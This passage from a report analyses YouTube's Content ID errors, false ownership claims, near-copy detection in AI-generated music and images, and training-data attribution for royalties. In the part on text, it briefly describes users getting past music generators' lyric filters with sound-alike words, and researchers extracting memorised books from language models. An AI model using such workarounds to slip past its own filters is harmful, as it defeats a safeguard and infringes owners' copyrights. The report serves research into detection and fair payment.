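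The same reluctance appears in laboratory research. *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process* (Fiala and Husovec, 2018) describes a pattern in which claimants complain too much, platforms remove too much and creators defend themselves too little. The study recreated this pattern in a laboratory, then tested a remedy. Some creators object publicly instead of using YouTube's form. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines videos in which creators challenge claims in front of their audiences. Those complaints count toward the 0.51% only if the creator also filed a dispute.

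*Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) describes a study of 83,676 videos in Germany and France. The researchers concluded that YouTube significantly under-reported copyright removals, because it attributed many to "unknown reasons" or to the deletion of an account.

The dispute rate is somewhat useful for comparing tools. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automatic ones. In 2025, they contested 9.9% of removals requested through the web form. These gaps suggest that uploaders object less often when software handles the obvious cases than when a person searches for violations or when anyone can request a removal through a form. The dispute rate doesn't measure how many automatic claims are wrong.

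### An audit with known answers

A tester can measure accuracy by uploading works whose legal status is clear. The music professor Ulrich Kaiser did this on a small scale. He had uploaded a video about one of his projects, with old recordings in the background, and received a claim in less than three minutes. The claim was for a recording of a piece by the 17th-century composer Biber. The recording was first published in 1962, so it was free to use under German law. Kaiser contested the claim and soon had his video back. He then opened a test account, uploaded more copyright-free recordings and received claims for music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

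Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert ran a much larger test for *Out of Tune*, whose results appeared in outline in 2025. They uploaded several thousand private videos and checked which ones Content ID claimed. It flagged 45% of the uploads it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged.

The share of Content ID's claims that are wrong could be much lower than 45%. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos with music, 980 with protected recordings and 20 with free ones. At the audit's rates, Content ID would claim 539 of the protected recordings and 9 of the free ones, so fewer than 2% of its 548 claims would be wrong. But anyone who uploaded a free recording would still have a 45% chance of a wrong claim. The audit can therefore be right even if the overall error rate is low, and a teacher with a collection of old recordings could learn very little from the overall rate. The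 actual mix of uploads on YouTube is unknown, so the 2% is only an illustration.

Bechtold and colleagues call the software advanced and attribute the wrong claims mainly to copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to. They trace the imbalances in enforcement primarily to YouTube's rules on who can use Content ID. Major labels use the system more effectively than independent ones, so it protects their music better.

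That explanation fits the way the system works. An independent musician's song will go unclaimed if nobody has registered it, however good the matching is. A free recording can attract a claim only if somebody has registered it or something very like it. Both errors can come from missing or wrong entries in the database. But the 45% miss rate includes both unregistered works and any that the software failed to recognise, and these two problems have different remedies.

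The audit also found that Content ID fails to account for differences in copyright between countries. Kaiser's 1962 recording, for example, is out of copyright in Germany, but US law protects recordings of that age until 2067, so a claim on it can be correct for American viewers and wrong for German ones. Content ID already lets owners set a different policy for each country, but someone has to enter the right dates.

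Other platforms seem to pay even less attention to borders. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the moderation decisions that very large platforms report under EU law, found that 99% of the decisions applied uniformly across the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any territory-specific moderation. The study covers all moderation, so it cannot show how often the platforms made copyright errors.

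### Claims by people who own nothing

In the best-documented abuse of Content ID, Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company called MediaMuv to collect royalties on other people's music. They falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). Teran was sentenced to 70 months in prison.

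MediaMuv had no access to Content ID of its own and worked through a third-party company that YouTube trusted, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* explains. The two men looked for Latin music that was not yet earning anyone money on YouTube and claimed it as their own. This choice made disputes unlikely. A fan who uploads an old favourite knows that the song belongs to somebody else, so has little reason to question a claim from a company with a plausible name. The real owners were not using the system, so no competing claim appeared.

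Batista was sentenced to 46 months in prison. About 800 artists came forward, and the two men agreed to repay $3,365,352.85, roughly 14% of what they had taken. More than a third of the repayment went to a single claim that the RIAA, the American record labels' association, filed for hundreds of artists. Many owners of the other songs presumably never learned of the fraud.

This kind of error barely shows up in the dispute figures. The software may have matched all 50,000 songs correctly and still sent every payment to the wrong people.

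Honest mistakes have a similar effect. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that registered a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. This led to claims against other news channels, independent creators and NASA itself. A talk show that registers a whole episode can end up claiming a film-maker's own upload of a clip from their film, and a musician who rents a beat and registers the finished song can end up claiming songs by everyone else who rented it. A YouTube team looks for suspicious reference files and asks the owners to review them. If an owner doesn't respond, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim that came from it.

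Because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, YouTube limits access to Content ID. YouTube's web form for requesting removals is open to anyone. In the second half of 2023, the company rejected about 6% of the removals requested through the form as probable false claims of ownership and a similar share as otherwise invalid. It reported that the rate of attempted abuse through the form was more than ten times the rate through its other tools.

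Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, ran into the form's problems in the autumn of 2026. Her 50-second recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns, had gained 125,000 views on YouTube. Gault's *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (2026) reports that Media Nov Records, a company with some 500 channels of AI-generated material, had the video removed. YouTube refused both of Shokin's objections and told her to contact the claimant, who did not reply. The day after Gault's article appeared, IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn the claim and YouTube had restored the recording. Such refusals were not unusual. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only about a fifth of the formal objections it received.

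YouTube's restrictions and the audit's complaint are therefore parts of the same problem. Opening Content ID to every songwriter would let independent musicians register their work, but it would also admit people like those behind MediaMuv. Keeping it closed leaves most musicians' work unregistered, which is the kind of music MediaMuv made its money from. Requiring stricter proof of ownership for each song would help with both access and false claims, but it would take YouTube and the labels more time and money than they spend now.

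Poor ownership records are common in the rest of the music business too. Hypebot's *Even the Biggest Songs in History Have Metadata Problems* (2026) describes research that used AI to find questionable links in royalty data, including for very famous songs. The research raised doubts about whether songwriters receive the right payments.

### Lawful work that creators change or drop

Automatic claims also affect videos that are never claimed. In *Copyright Gossip*, Kaye and Gray (2021) analysed 144 videos from 2017 to 2019 in which YouTube creators talked about copyright. In 57 of them, creators complained of false claims, and in 24 they said disputing a claim was pointless. Some recommended cutting or replacing the claimed music whether or not the claim was right. Others suggested changing the pitch of a song or the colours of a film clip so the software would not recognise it. One creator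 replaced a claimed song with a comic version in their own voice.

This pressure affects critics in particular, because they have to show the work they discuss. EFF found that reviewers choose the shortest extract instead of the best one, and that few music critics include the music. It also describes a ten-hour white noise video that received a claim on less than a second of its sound, along with five other bad matches.

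Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, found similar habits beyond YouTube. They interviewed 14 artists in EU countries, most of them painters, illustrators or photographers, who promoted their work on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms. Nine had lost a post over copyright or knew somebody who had. A rock poster designer lost a video because the band's music was playing in the room, although he worked with the band. A Bulgarian artist deleted or distorted the sound in her exhibition videos before posting them, and altered paintings that resembled someone else's. Several used only the music on Instagram's approved list. Artists rarely appealed, because they expected no answer.

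Neither study can show how much lawful work people have given up. Kaye and Gray searched for videos about copyright claims, and people with a grievance are more likely to make such a video. Dergacheva and Katzenbach's artists volunteered after a survey, and some of what they avoided, such as lip-synching to a hit song in a promotional video, may well have needed a licence. An earlier study, *This Video is Unavailable*, tracked 1,839 music-video parodies on YouTube but found that opaque automatic systems made the rights holders' behaviour hard to study.

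YouTube has recently made it easier for creators to give in to a claim. Creators outside the European Economic Area can now replace a claimed song with one of four AI-generated instrumentals, according to *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026). This helps creators who want to clear a claim quickly. But a creator who was using the song lawfully loses it without a dispute, and if the use was unlawful, the songwriter loses the advertising money once the AI track replaces the song.

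### What carries over to a generator

Revenue sharing for AI-generated outputs would have the same ownership problem. A company that paid for its generator's near-copies would also have to choose between letting anyone register works and limiting registration to a short list of trusted companies.

False claims would be harder to discover on a generator than on YouTube. Shokin noticed that her video was gone because it was hers, but a generator's users have no such stake in who receives the 1.5 cents. A company that registered thousands of forgotten songs could collect money from matches for years without a complaint, much as MediaMuv did with fans' uploads. A generator's dispute rate might be close to zero, but that would not be evidence that the claims were accurate.

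Small payments limit the damage from false claims, though. If two in every 200 songs matched something, a service with two million subscribers would pay matched owners about $60,000 a month under the more generous rule in the earlier example. MediaMuv, by comparison, took $23.4 million. A thief would make more money elsewhere, but the service would also have very little money for checking claims.

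Content ID's common mistakes include claims on videos whose makers have bought a licence, reviews that quote a few seconds of a song, and musicians' own recordings. These mistakes would mostly disappear with a music generator, because its ordinary user has no licence for the software to overlook and no recording of their own. But a user who uploads audio for the model to extend or rework may well have written the melody, and would need a proper way to dispute a claim.

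An AI service has the user's prompt, which Content ID lacks, and could use it to help tell copying from coincidence. If a user types the lyrics of "Atemlos" and the resulting song matches "Atemlos", the service has two independent signs of copying. If the prompt asks for quiet guitar music and four notes match a registered tune, coincidence is much more likely. The service could pay automatically when both the prompt and the match suggest copying, and require a longer match when the prompt doesn't. That should reduce false positives, but it wouldn't prevent payments to a company that wrongly registered a reference file.

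Checking songs before release would also spare users the late claims that YouTube creators can receive years after publishing, when a new reference file arrives or the matching software changes. But a generator that checks each song only once will miss owners who register later. Its operator could keep fingerprints of every song and check them again, or start payments to late registrants only when they register. The second policy is simpler but favours owners who registered early.

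A user of an AI music generator has less at stake than a YouTube creator, with no channel or advertising income to lose, and can rewrite a flagged chorus with one click. Users would therefore probably accept claims even more readily than creators do, including claims on folk tunes that anyone may use. Anyone who later published the song on YouTube would also face Content ID, and would know less than most uploaders about where the melody came from.

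YouTube has more experience with automatic payment than any other company, but has so far not offered it for a person's face or voice. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that claims over AI-generated likenesses now appear in the same menu as Content ID claims, but they only block videos and don't share revenue. YouTube began to detect singing voices in December 2026, and artists can request removal or leave the video up, according to Diab (2026) in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

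### Evidence that could settle the argument

The overall error rate is the easiest missing figure to obtain. Auditors could draw 2,000 Content ID claims at random, most of which nobody would have disputed, and determine who owned the material in each. If 5% were wrong, they could estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. They would need a separate sample of old recordings, folk songs and independent releases, because a random draw would contain too few to measure the problem Bechtold and colleagues found.

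EU law already requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. Such a report would add little if the platform counted as errors only decisions it reversed after a complaint, because the error rate would then have the same weakness as the dispute rate.

A second upload could show whether Content ID misses recordings because of its access rules or its technology. Researchers could get the independent recordings it missed registered, then upload the same videos again. If nearly all of them now matched, missing reference files were the cause, and a generator could avoid the problem by accepting more reference files. If many still went unmatched, wider access would not be enough. To check for false claims, YouTube or an outside body could ask for proof of ownership for a random sample of registered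 works, weighted toward songs that reached the database through intermediaries.

None of this would replace a test on a generator. The sample of Udio's logs that Sony is due to receive may help show how often near-copies occur, but not whom a matching system would pay for them. A good test would use prompts that reliably produce near-copies of songs from major labels, independent musicians and writers who have registered nothing, as well as tunes that are out of copyright. Researchers would then compare who was paid with who owns each song, which would require access to the service's accounts. The results for independent musicians would matter most, because Content ID's record is weakest for them.

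## How accurately near-copies can be detected

Even with perfect ownership records, a service can pay the right owner only if its software finds the right work. YouTube mostly looks for copies of existing recordings and films, while a generator's operator has to look for someone else's melody or character inside a newly generated song or picture. Software can do this well for text, but tests from 2025 and 2026 show error rates for music and pictures that are high enough to matter at the scale of a service like Suno.

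### How software compares works

The best-established method finds copies of a particular recording. Avery Wang described it in 2003 for Shazam, the song-identification app. The software computes a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and keeps only the loudest peaks. It pairs up neighbouring peaks and stores each pair's two frequencies and the time between them, along with the name of the recording and the moment the pair occurs.

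To identify a clip, the software looks up the clip's pairs. Many will match unrelated recordings by chance, so it also checks the timing. Suppose pairs from seconds 2, 5 and 9 of the clip match pairs at seconds 62, 65 and 69 of "Daddy Cool". All three are 60 seconds later, so the clip is almost certainly the passage that begins a minute into the record. Chance matches would have scattered offsets, such as 14, 131 and 77 seconds. Noise in the bar adds peaks but leaves many of the loudest ones where they were.

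Peak-based fingerprinting fails when the peaks move. Raising a recording by two semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.12, so a peak at 440 hertz moves to 494 and the stored pairs no longer match. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* by training neural networks on recordings they had stretched, shifted in pitch, filtered and compressed. Their fingerprints can also locate the matching passage, but they are still designed to match the same recording.

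A cover version shares no recording with the original, so a matcher has to ignore the key, the tempo and the singer. This is fairly simple with written notes. The tunes C–D–E–G and D–E–F♯–A both rise by two, two and three semitones, so software that stores the steps between notes gets the same sequence in either key. It can then count how many short runs of steps two tunes share. *SSIMuse* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended note-based comparison to music with chords by treating the score as a picture and trying different keys, starting points and note lengths.

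Recordings come without written notes, and extracting the melody from a full mix is still an unsolved problem, according to *ARIA* (2026), a framework for analysing which training music influenced an output. Most cover-song matchers therefore work directly on the sound. One of the strongest is CLEWS, developed at Sony AI and described in *Supervised Contrastive Learning from Weakly-Labeled Audio Segments for Musical Version Matching* (Serrà, Araz and colleagues, 2025). It cuts music into 20-second segments, and a neural network turns each segment into a list of 1,024 numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to segments from two versions of a song and different lists to segments from different songs. The software reports a match if the distance between two lists is below a threshold.

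Short segments matter because a generated song may copy only one chorus. Earlier systems mostly compared whole songs and lost accuracy quickly on short clips. CLEWS stayed accurate down to about 10 seconds but got worse at 5, a length at which Serrà and colleagues found that even people sometimes could not tell whether two clips came from the same song. It scored 0.876 on a collection of known covers and 0.774 on a larger, more realistic collection, where a score of 1 means that the search always ranks every other version of a song above different songs. Sony has not announced a product based on this work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising*.

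Image matching works the same way. Older systems reduced a picture to a short code that changed little after resizing or recompression. Newer ones, called copy descriptors, use a neural network trained to give a picture and its cropped or recoloured copies nearly the same list of numbers. Text matching is the simplest. The software breaks an output into overlapping runs of words and looks up each run in an index of reference texts, much as GitHub's filter does with 150 characters of code.

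### Why a generated copy is harder to find

When somebody uploads a record to YouTube, the audio in the video comes from the record, even if a phone or compression has degraded it. When Suno's system produced its version of "Daddy Cool", it made a new performance with a new voice and new instruments, so a recording fingerprint had no copied audio to match. GEMA's claim concerned only the compositions, as Simmons & Simmons notes, not the recordings.

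A human cover is also a new performance, but it usually keeps most of the song, and the uploader usually identifies it. A generated copy may keep eight bars and then diverge from the original, under a title the user made up. A generated picture can repeat a photograph's pose, framing and lighting without repeating any of its pixels. Text is the exception, because "Atemlos durch die Nacht" is the same four words whether a person or a model writes them.

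Cover-song matching is therefore the natural tool for finding near-copies in generated music, but its developers trained it on versions made by people, and generators alter music in different ways.

### Tests on generated music

The largest test so far is *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026), by Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues, some of whom work at Orfium, a music-rights company. They started with 70 real plagiarism allegations between human songwriters and extracted the 20-second passages in dispute. They had three openly available music generators re-create these passages, then changed the pitch or tempo of the results. The benchmark has 350,654 pairs of clips, of which 113,690 are copies.

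The first method used CLEWS with a fixed threshold, a distance of 986.4 on the scale used, which was tuned to prioritize avoiding false accusations over avoiding missed copies. The second used a classifier trained on the number-by-number differences between the two lists, so it could take into account which differences matter as well as how large they are.

| Kind of copy | Fixed threshold: copies found | Flags that were right | Trained classifier: copies found | Flags that were right |
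|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording, pitch or tempo changed | 95% | 97% | 99% | 87% |
| Alleged plagiarism by a person | 31% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| AI re-creation | 15% | 84% | 57% | 75% |
| AI re-creation, pitch or tempo changed | 10% | 79% | 50% | 72% |

The fixed threshold found nearly all the altered originals, which resemble ordinary re-uploads, but missed 85% of the AI re-creations. The trained classifier missed nearly half of the re-creations. The published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 6% of the pairs that were not copies, compared with about 1% for the fixed threshold. Those pairs were harder than average because Koutsikos and colleagues had picked two thirds of them for their similarity.

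The test may understate how accurately the near-copies that matter can be detected, because it counts everything a generator re-created from the original as a copy, whether or not a listener would recognise the song. The generators in the test worked from the audio itself, while Suno's users mostly type lyrics and a style, which may produce results closer to the original melody or further from it.

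*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested MixAudio, a generator that takes recordings as prompts and produces separate instrumental parts. The researchers work mainly at Neutune, the Korean company behind MixAudio. They compared 994 generated parts with the training music using four matchers, and set each matcher's threshold so that it flagged the most similar 5% of outputs made from songs the model had never seen. Together, the matchers flagged 171 parts. Three listeners, who didn't know which matcher had flagged each part, confirmed 32 as copies.

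Neutune's own matcher, musicDNA, found 29 of the 32 and wrongly flagged 30 other parts. CLEWS found 22 and wrongly flagged 38. CLAP, a general-purpose audio tool that mostly responds to the kind of sound, found one. Kim and colleagues also ran a test that the developers of the MusicGen generator had used, which reports a copy when at least 80% of the audio tokens are identical. It flagged four parts, all wrongly, so a negative result from such a test is very weak evidence that a generator doesn't copy.

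The 32 copies were unusual because in 31 cases the training catalogue held the same recording twice and the generator had received one of the two as its prompt. None was a familiar tune played on different instruments, as in the "Daddy Cool" case. The model produced no vocals, the researchers did the listening themselves, and a copy that all four matchers missed would not appear in the results. The study is therefore better evidence about which tools fail than about how well the best one would work on Suno's songs.

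Detectors tend to look more accurate when their developers test them on their own material. For *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) altered the instruments, chords, key and tempo of 1,568 instrumental pieces while keeping the melody, and trained a model to recognise the matching pairs. Their software compares 10-second windows, treats a similarity score above 0.5 as a match, and calls two pieces copies if more than a fifth of each piece's windows match. It reached 97% accuracy on 78 held-out pieces, but it flagged 6% of unrelated pairs, and some of the "copies" it recognised were pieces compared with themselves. Lu and colleagues also suspected that it was responding partly to the music's texture rather than only to its melody.

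### How often generators copy

Nobody has published a near-copy rate for a large commercial music service. Among 994 generated parts, Kim and colleagues found one that copied a recording the model had not received as a prompt. When they generated that part eight more times from the same inputs, every result was a copy, but none was when they left out the backing track. A copy can therefore be rare across all outputs and still be almost certain for a user who supplies particular inputs.

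*YuE* (2025), which presents an open song generator, used a cover-song matcher to compare 1,200 outputs with training songs. The similarity scores were well below those of known covers, but the paper had no threshold for a copy, so it could not give a rate of copying. *PopMelodyGen* (2026), which presents a tool trained mostly on artificial tunes, compared 12,960 melodies with the licensed pop songs it had used, but not with unlicensed ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity to the nearest song was 0.061 and the highest was 0.336, and the paper reports no obvious near-duplicates on inspection.

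GEMA's recordings can't show how often near-copies occur either, because GEMA picked the closest results. *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today*, a commentary by the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026), repeats a courtroom account that GEMA needed four attempts for "Mambo No. 5" and 124 for "Big in Japan". McBrearty thinks four attempts should worry Suno much more than 124. The number of attempts matters a great deal for estimating how many near-copies a service will have to handle, but a detector has to catch a near-copy whether it took one attempt or a hundred.

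*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure memorisation. It also cites research showing that one type of audio model memorises more when its training set is smaller. If that holds for commercial song generators, replacing millions of scraped recordings with a smaller licensed catalogue could increase copying from that catalogue, though the owners would have agreed to their recordings being used.

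### Images and text

The strictest recent test for images used edited pictures, not generated ones. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) searched registries of up to 98,985 images for altered copies. With one false match allowed per ten million comparisons, the best copy detector found 75.5% of the altered images, and the best one whose licence permits commercial use found 65%. Most false matches came from a product catalogue full of nearly identical pictures. A service that protects cartoon characters or film posters would probably have the same problem.

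Studies of image generators usually measure how much a model copies, without deciding which outputs are copies. *FPAN* (2025), which proposes a way of reducing copying, finds the most similar training image for each output and reports the similarity score that only the top 5% of outputs exceed. An average would hide the problem, because most outputs don't closely resemble any training image. A service could not use a score of this kind to decide which user's picture to withhold or whom to pay.

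The tests that label individual images are small. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) uses about 1,200 pairs, of which roughly 25 are exact copies, so a single miss lowers the hit rate for exact copies by about four percentage points. *CopyJudge* (2025) compared standard copy measures on 60 infringing and 60 non-infringing images from three generators, and on 4,000 pairs that people had scored for similarity. The standard measures did poorly on the infringement task because they are designed to detect the same picture, and an infringing image can be a new picture of the same character, such as SpongeBob in a new pose.

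In text, long copied passages are easy to find, and researchers have measured them in detail. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books by moving a window through each book to see which passages the model had stored. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely, but memorisation varied widely between books and models. The fifty-word limit in *Kadrey* is therefore evidence about those plaintiffs' books but little evidence about famous ones. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers also recovered long passages from four commercial models.

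Word matching misses translations and close paraphrases. The *Tutorial* describes research in which users got past music generators' lyric filters by replacing the words with others that sound alike, and the generators still produced the memorised song. A service would have to check the finished audio as well as the typed lyrics.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of near-copies and wrongly flags 1% of other outputs, half the rate assumed for lawful requests in the earlier filter example. If a service produces 1,000,000 outputs a day and 1% of them are near-copies, the detector correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 near-copies and wrongly flags 9,900 of the other 990,000 outputs. Only 49% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies 99% of outputs correctly.

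Improving the hit rate would hardly help, because even a detector that caught every near-copy would raise 9,900 false flags along with 10,000 correct ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 990 false flags, and 91% of all flags would then be correct.

The measured detectors would do much worse on the same million outputs:

| Detector | Near-copies caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share correct |
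|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Assumed, stricter | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| musicDNA, as Kim and colleagues tested it | 91% | 3% | 9,100 | 29,700 | 23% |
| Trained classifier of Koutsikos and colleagues, on AI re-creations | 57% | 6% | 5,700 | 59,400 | 9% |

Neither developer tuned its detector for this task, and a stricter threshold would improve the figures in the last column but miss more copies. The result also depends on how common near-copies are. If they make up 0.1% of outputs, which is closer to what Kim and colleagues found for unprompted copies, even the stricter assumed detector produces 950 correct flags and 999 false ones.

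The 1% in the example is a false-match rate per output, and that rate rises with the size of the catalogue because a service has to compare each output with every work it protects. If one comparison in ten million gives a false match, an output checked against 100,000 works has about a 1% chance of a false match. An output checked against ten million works would get one false match on average. To wrongly flag just 0.1% of outputs with a catalogue that size, the software could make only one error in ten billion comparisons, assuming errors are independent.

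The 6% rate in the table was measured on single pairs, so that classifier could not search a large catalogue alone. A service could use it to check a few candidates from a faster search. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend it only for selecting cases for expert review.

### What a false flag costs

If the service refuses flagged outputs, it denies 9,900 people a day a lawful song or picture. They can try again, but a prompt that triggers a false match once may well do so repeatedly.

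With revenue sharing, users still get their songs even when a match is wrong. At the 1.5 cents a song used earlier, the wrong owners receive $148.50 a day, or about $15 at the stricter setting. Paying people to check the flags would cost far more.

Small errors can still add up when they all favour the same person. If the software wrongly matches a standard blues riff to one registered song, it will pay that song's owner every time somebody asks for blues. A thousand such outputs a day would bring in about $5,500 a year, enough to tempt people to register the most generic music they can find. The user also loses more if the flag follows their song to a streaming service, where the supposed owner might claim all its royalties.

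Blocking and payment therefore call for different thresholds. An unlicensed service facing a court order like OpenAI's has good reason to refuse any doubtful output. A licensed service that pays for matches can require a closer match, because a missed copy costs the owner 1.5 cents and the licence presumably covers the use anyway. This advantage of payment does not extend to owners outside the licence, whose missed copies remain infringements.

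### Similar is not the same as infringing

If a user sets a school's name and motto to the tune of "Ode to Joy", a good melody matcher will link the result to dozens of modern recordings. The match is correct, but nobody is owed anything because Beethoven died in 1827. The software also cannot distinguish a parody or a critic's four-bar quotation from a plain copy. To handle these cases correctly, a service needs copyright dates for each country, a record of licences, and some judgement about the purpose of the use. The Content ID audit found errors caused by dates alone.

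Common musical material is harder to judge because whether a match counts as copying is a matter of degree. Much rock, pop and folk music uses the same three-chord progression, and Lu and colleagues treat such chords as free for everyone to use. Matchers sometimes flag common material anyway. Of the 25 parts that CLEWS flagged in one half of Kim and colleagues' test, six shared only commonplace elements such as a stock progression. A matcher could give less weight to phrases that occur in thousands of songs, but identifying them would require a large catalogue.

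A series of generic phrases can still amount to a copy. McBrearty examined several of the scores that GEMA published and found much generic material in them. But Suno's versions used the phrases in the same order and on the same words as the originals, bar after bar, and he judged the resemblance closer than shared style easily explains. He also found that Suno's versions sometimes used a more predictable chord than the original. He still doubts that the resemblance proves memorisation, because the riffs of famous songs have long circulated in covers and samples.

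Judges and software compare songs differently. A study of 17 German lawsuits, which Lu and colleagues cite, found that courts gave most weight to melody, followed by the overall impression. McBrearty reports that the Munich judges played the originals and Suno's versions in court and compared them by ear. Suno's lawyers wanted the judges to compare plain piano versions, which would have removed the disco sound and left the composition. The same choice arises with software, because a matcher that works from the full recording may pick up the sound as well as the composition.

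Court records suggest that music can often resemble an earlier work without infringing its copyright. In a dataset of 116 music copyright cases, presumably brought by people who thought the resemblance was strong, courts found infringement in 32 and rejected the claim in 66, and the parties settled the other 18. If a detector had correctly recognised the resemblance in all 116, treating each match as infringement would have been wrong in most of the cases that courts decided. A service that paid on every technical match would often pay people who could not have won in court, though at 1.5 cents it might choose to do so.

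### The test that would settle the question

There is no public benchmark of generated outputs labelled by qualified people. The closest is a listening study by Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026). *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* had 83 musically experienced listeners compare short excerpts in 300 cases, half of them involving AI music. The listeners chose which of two excerpts, if either, matched a third in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice or timbre (the character of the sound). They agreed most on melody, at about 82%, and least on harmony, at 75%. No automated measure followed their judgements well on every attribute. A cover-song measure did fairly well on melody and harmony, while general audio measures did better on voice and timbre.

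Most of the AI excerpts were unsuitable. In 120 cases a generator had been used to imitate a reference track, but listeners usually said that neither excerpt matched, and they agreed with one another little more than they would by chance. This supports the suspicion that many of the re-creations Koutsikos and colleagues counted as copies would not sound like copies to anyone. Only 30 cases came from published examples of suspected copying, including GEMA's. Listeners agreed on these about as well as on human covers and plagiarism cases, but Batlle-Roca and colleagues did not know which prompts had produced them or after how many attempts.

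A better benchmark would start with a random sample of songs from services such as Suno and Udio, with the prompts attached. Musicologists would compare each song with the closest works found by several matchers and with any work named in the prompt. They would record any disagreements, since a song that divides the experts is a poor test of software. Lawyers or former judges would then decide separately whether each recognisable use needed permission. The benchmark could score developers on both sets of judgments, and would require them to state the size of the catalogue they searched.

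The sample would need to be large. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing a watermark detector's false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand requires testing 3,688 unmarked items with no false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies to songs. If near-copies are as rare as one in a thousand, 10,000 random songs would contain only about ten. The organisers would therefore have to add songs from prompts chosen to produce copies, and report those results separately so that nobody mistook them for the everyday rate.

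Copyright makes such a benchmark hard to publish. Koutsikos and colleagues released their code and file lists without the audio, and Batlle-Roca and colleagues restricted access to their dataset, because both sets contain protected recordings. The organisers could keep the music on their own server and let developers submit detectors to run there, which would also stop developers from training on the answers. This would require cooperation between the record companies that hold the songs and the companies that run the generators and hold the prompts, and several of them are still suing each other.

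## Whether payment can follow influence when an output blends many sources

Even a perfect detector would find no match for the quiet guitar music under the cooking video, because the track contains nobody's recognisable work. A pool can still pay guitarists by a formula, such as their share of streams. A more ambitious plan is training-data attribution, which means estimating how much each training work contributed to a particular output and dividing the money accordingly. The estimates would have to be accurate and repeatable, and cost less than the 1.5 cents a song available to share.

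### Training the model again without one work

The most direct way to measure what a recording contributed is to train the model again without it. Researchers measure the probability that a model would produce the finished track token by token. The result is extremely small, so they work with its logarithm. The leave-one-out influence of a work on a track is:

log P(track, if trained on everything) − log P(track, if trained without the work)

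If the two values are −1,200 and −1,203, the influence is 3, and the full model was about 20 times as likely to produce exactly that track. A negative influence means the work made the track less likely.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) build a royalty scheme on this definition in *Computational Copyright*. They note that, because logarithms add, a work's influence on a whole song is the sum of its influence on each note. If a film-maker licensed only the chorus of a generated song, the service could calculate the royalties from the chorus alone.

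The definition fails when two training works are nearly the same. Suppose two labels each own a release of the same guitar recording. If the developer removes one, the model still learns the recording from the other and is almost as likely to generate the same track. Both releases therefore score about zero, even if the track depends heavily on that recording. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* that such duplication is common in training data. Repetition is also the main suspected cause of memorisation, so the works a model has memorised could earn the least.

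Leave-one-out scores are also impractical to compute, because a collection of 28,000 works requires training 28,000 new models. And since training starts from random numbers, two models trained on identical data differ a little, and one guitarist's effect may be smaller than that difference.

### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Suppose a model trained only on recording A scores 6 on some measure of how well it can produce a track, a model trained only on B scores 3, and a model trained on both scores 10. If A joins first, it adds 6 and B then adds 4. If B joins first, it adds 3 and A then adds 7. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

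- A: (6 + 7) / 2 = 6.5
- B: (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5

The Shapley shares add up to 10, whereas the leave-one-out scores of 7 and 4 add up to 11. The Shapley value also gives credit to duplicates. If A and B are copies of the same recording, and the score is 6 with either one or both, each gets 3 instead of the zero it would get under leave-one-out.

With more works, the calculation averages what each work adds across every order in which the works could be added. It is the only rule with four properties that most people would want. The payments add up to the total, works that contribute equally are paid the same, a work that adds nothing is paid nothing, and a work's payment for two outputs together is the sum of its payments for each.

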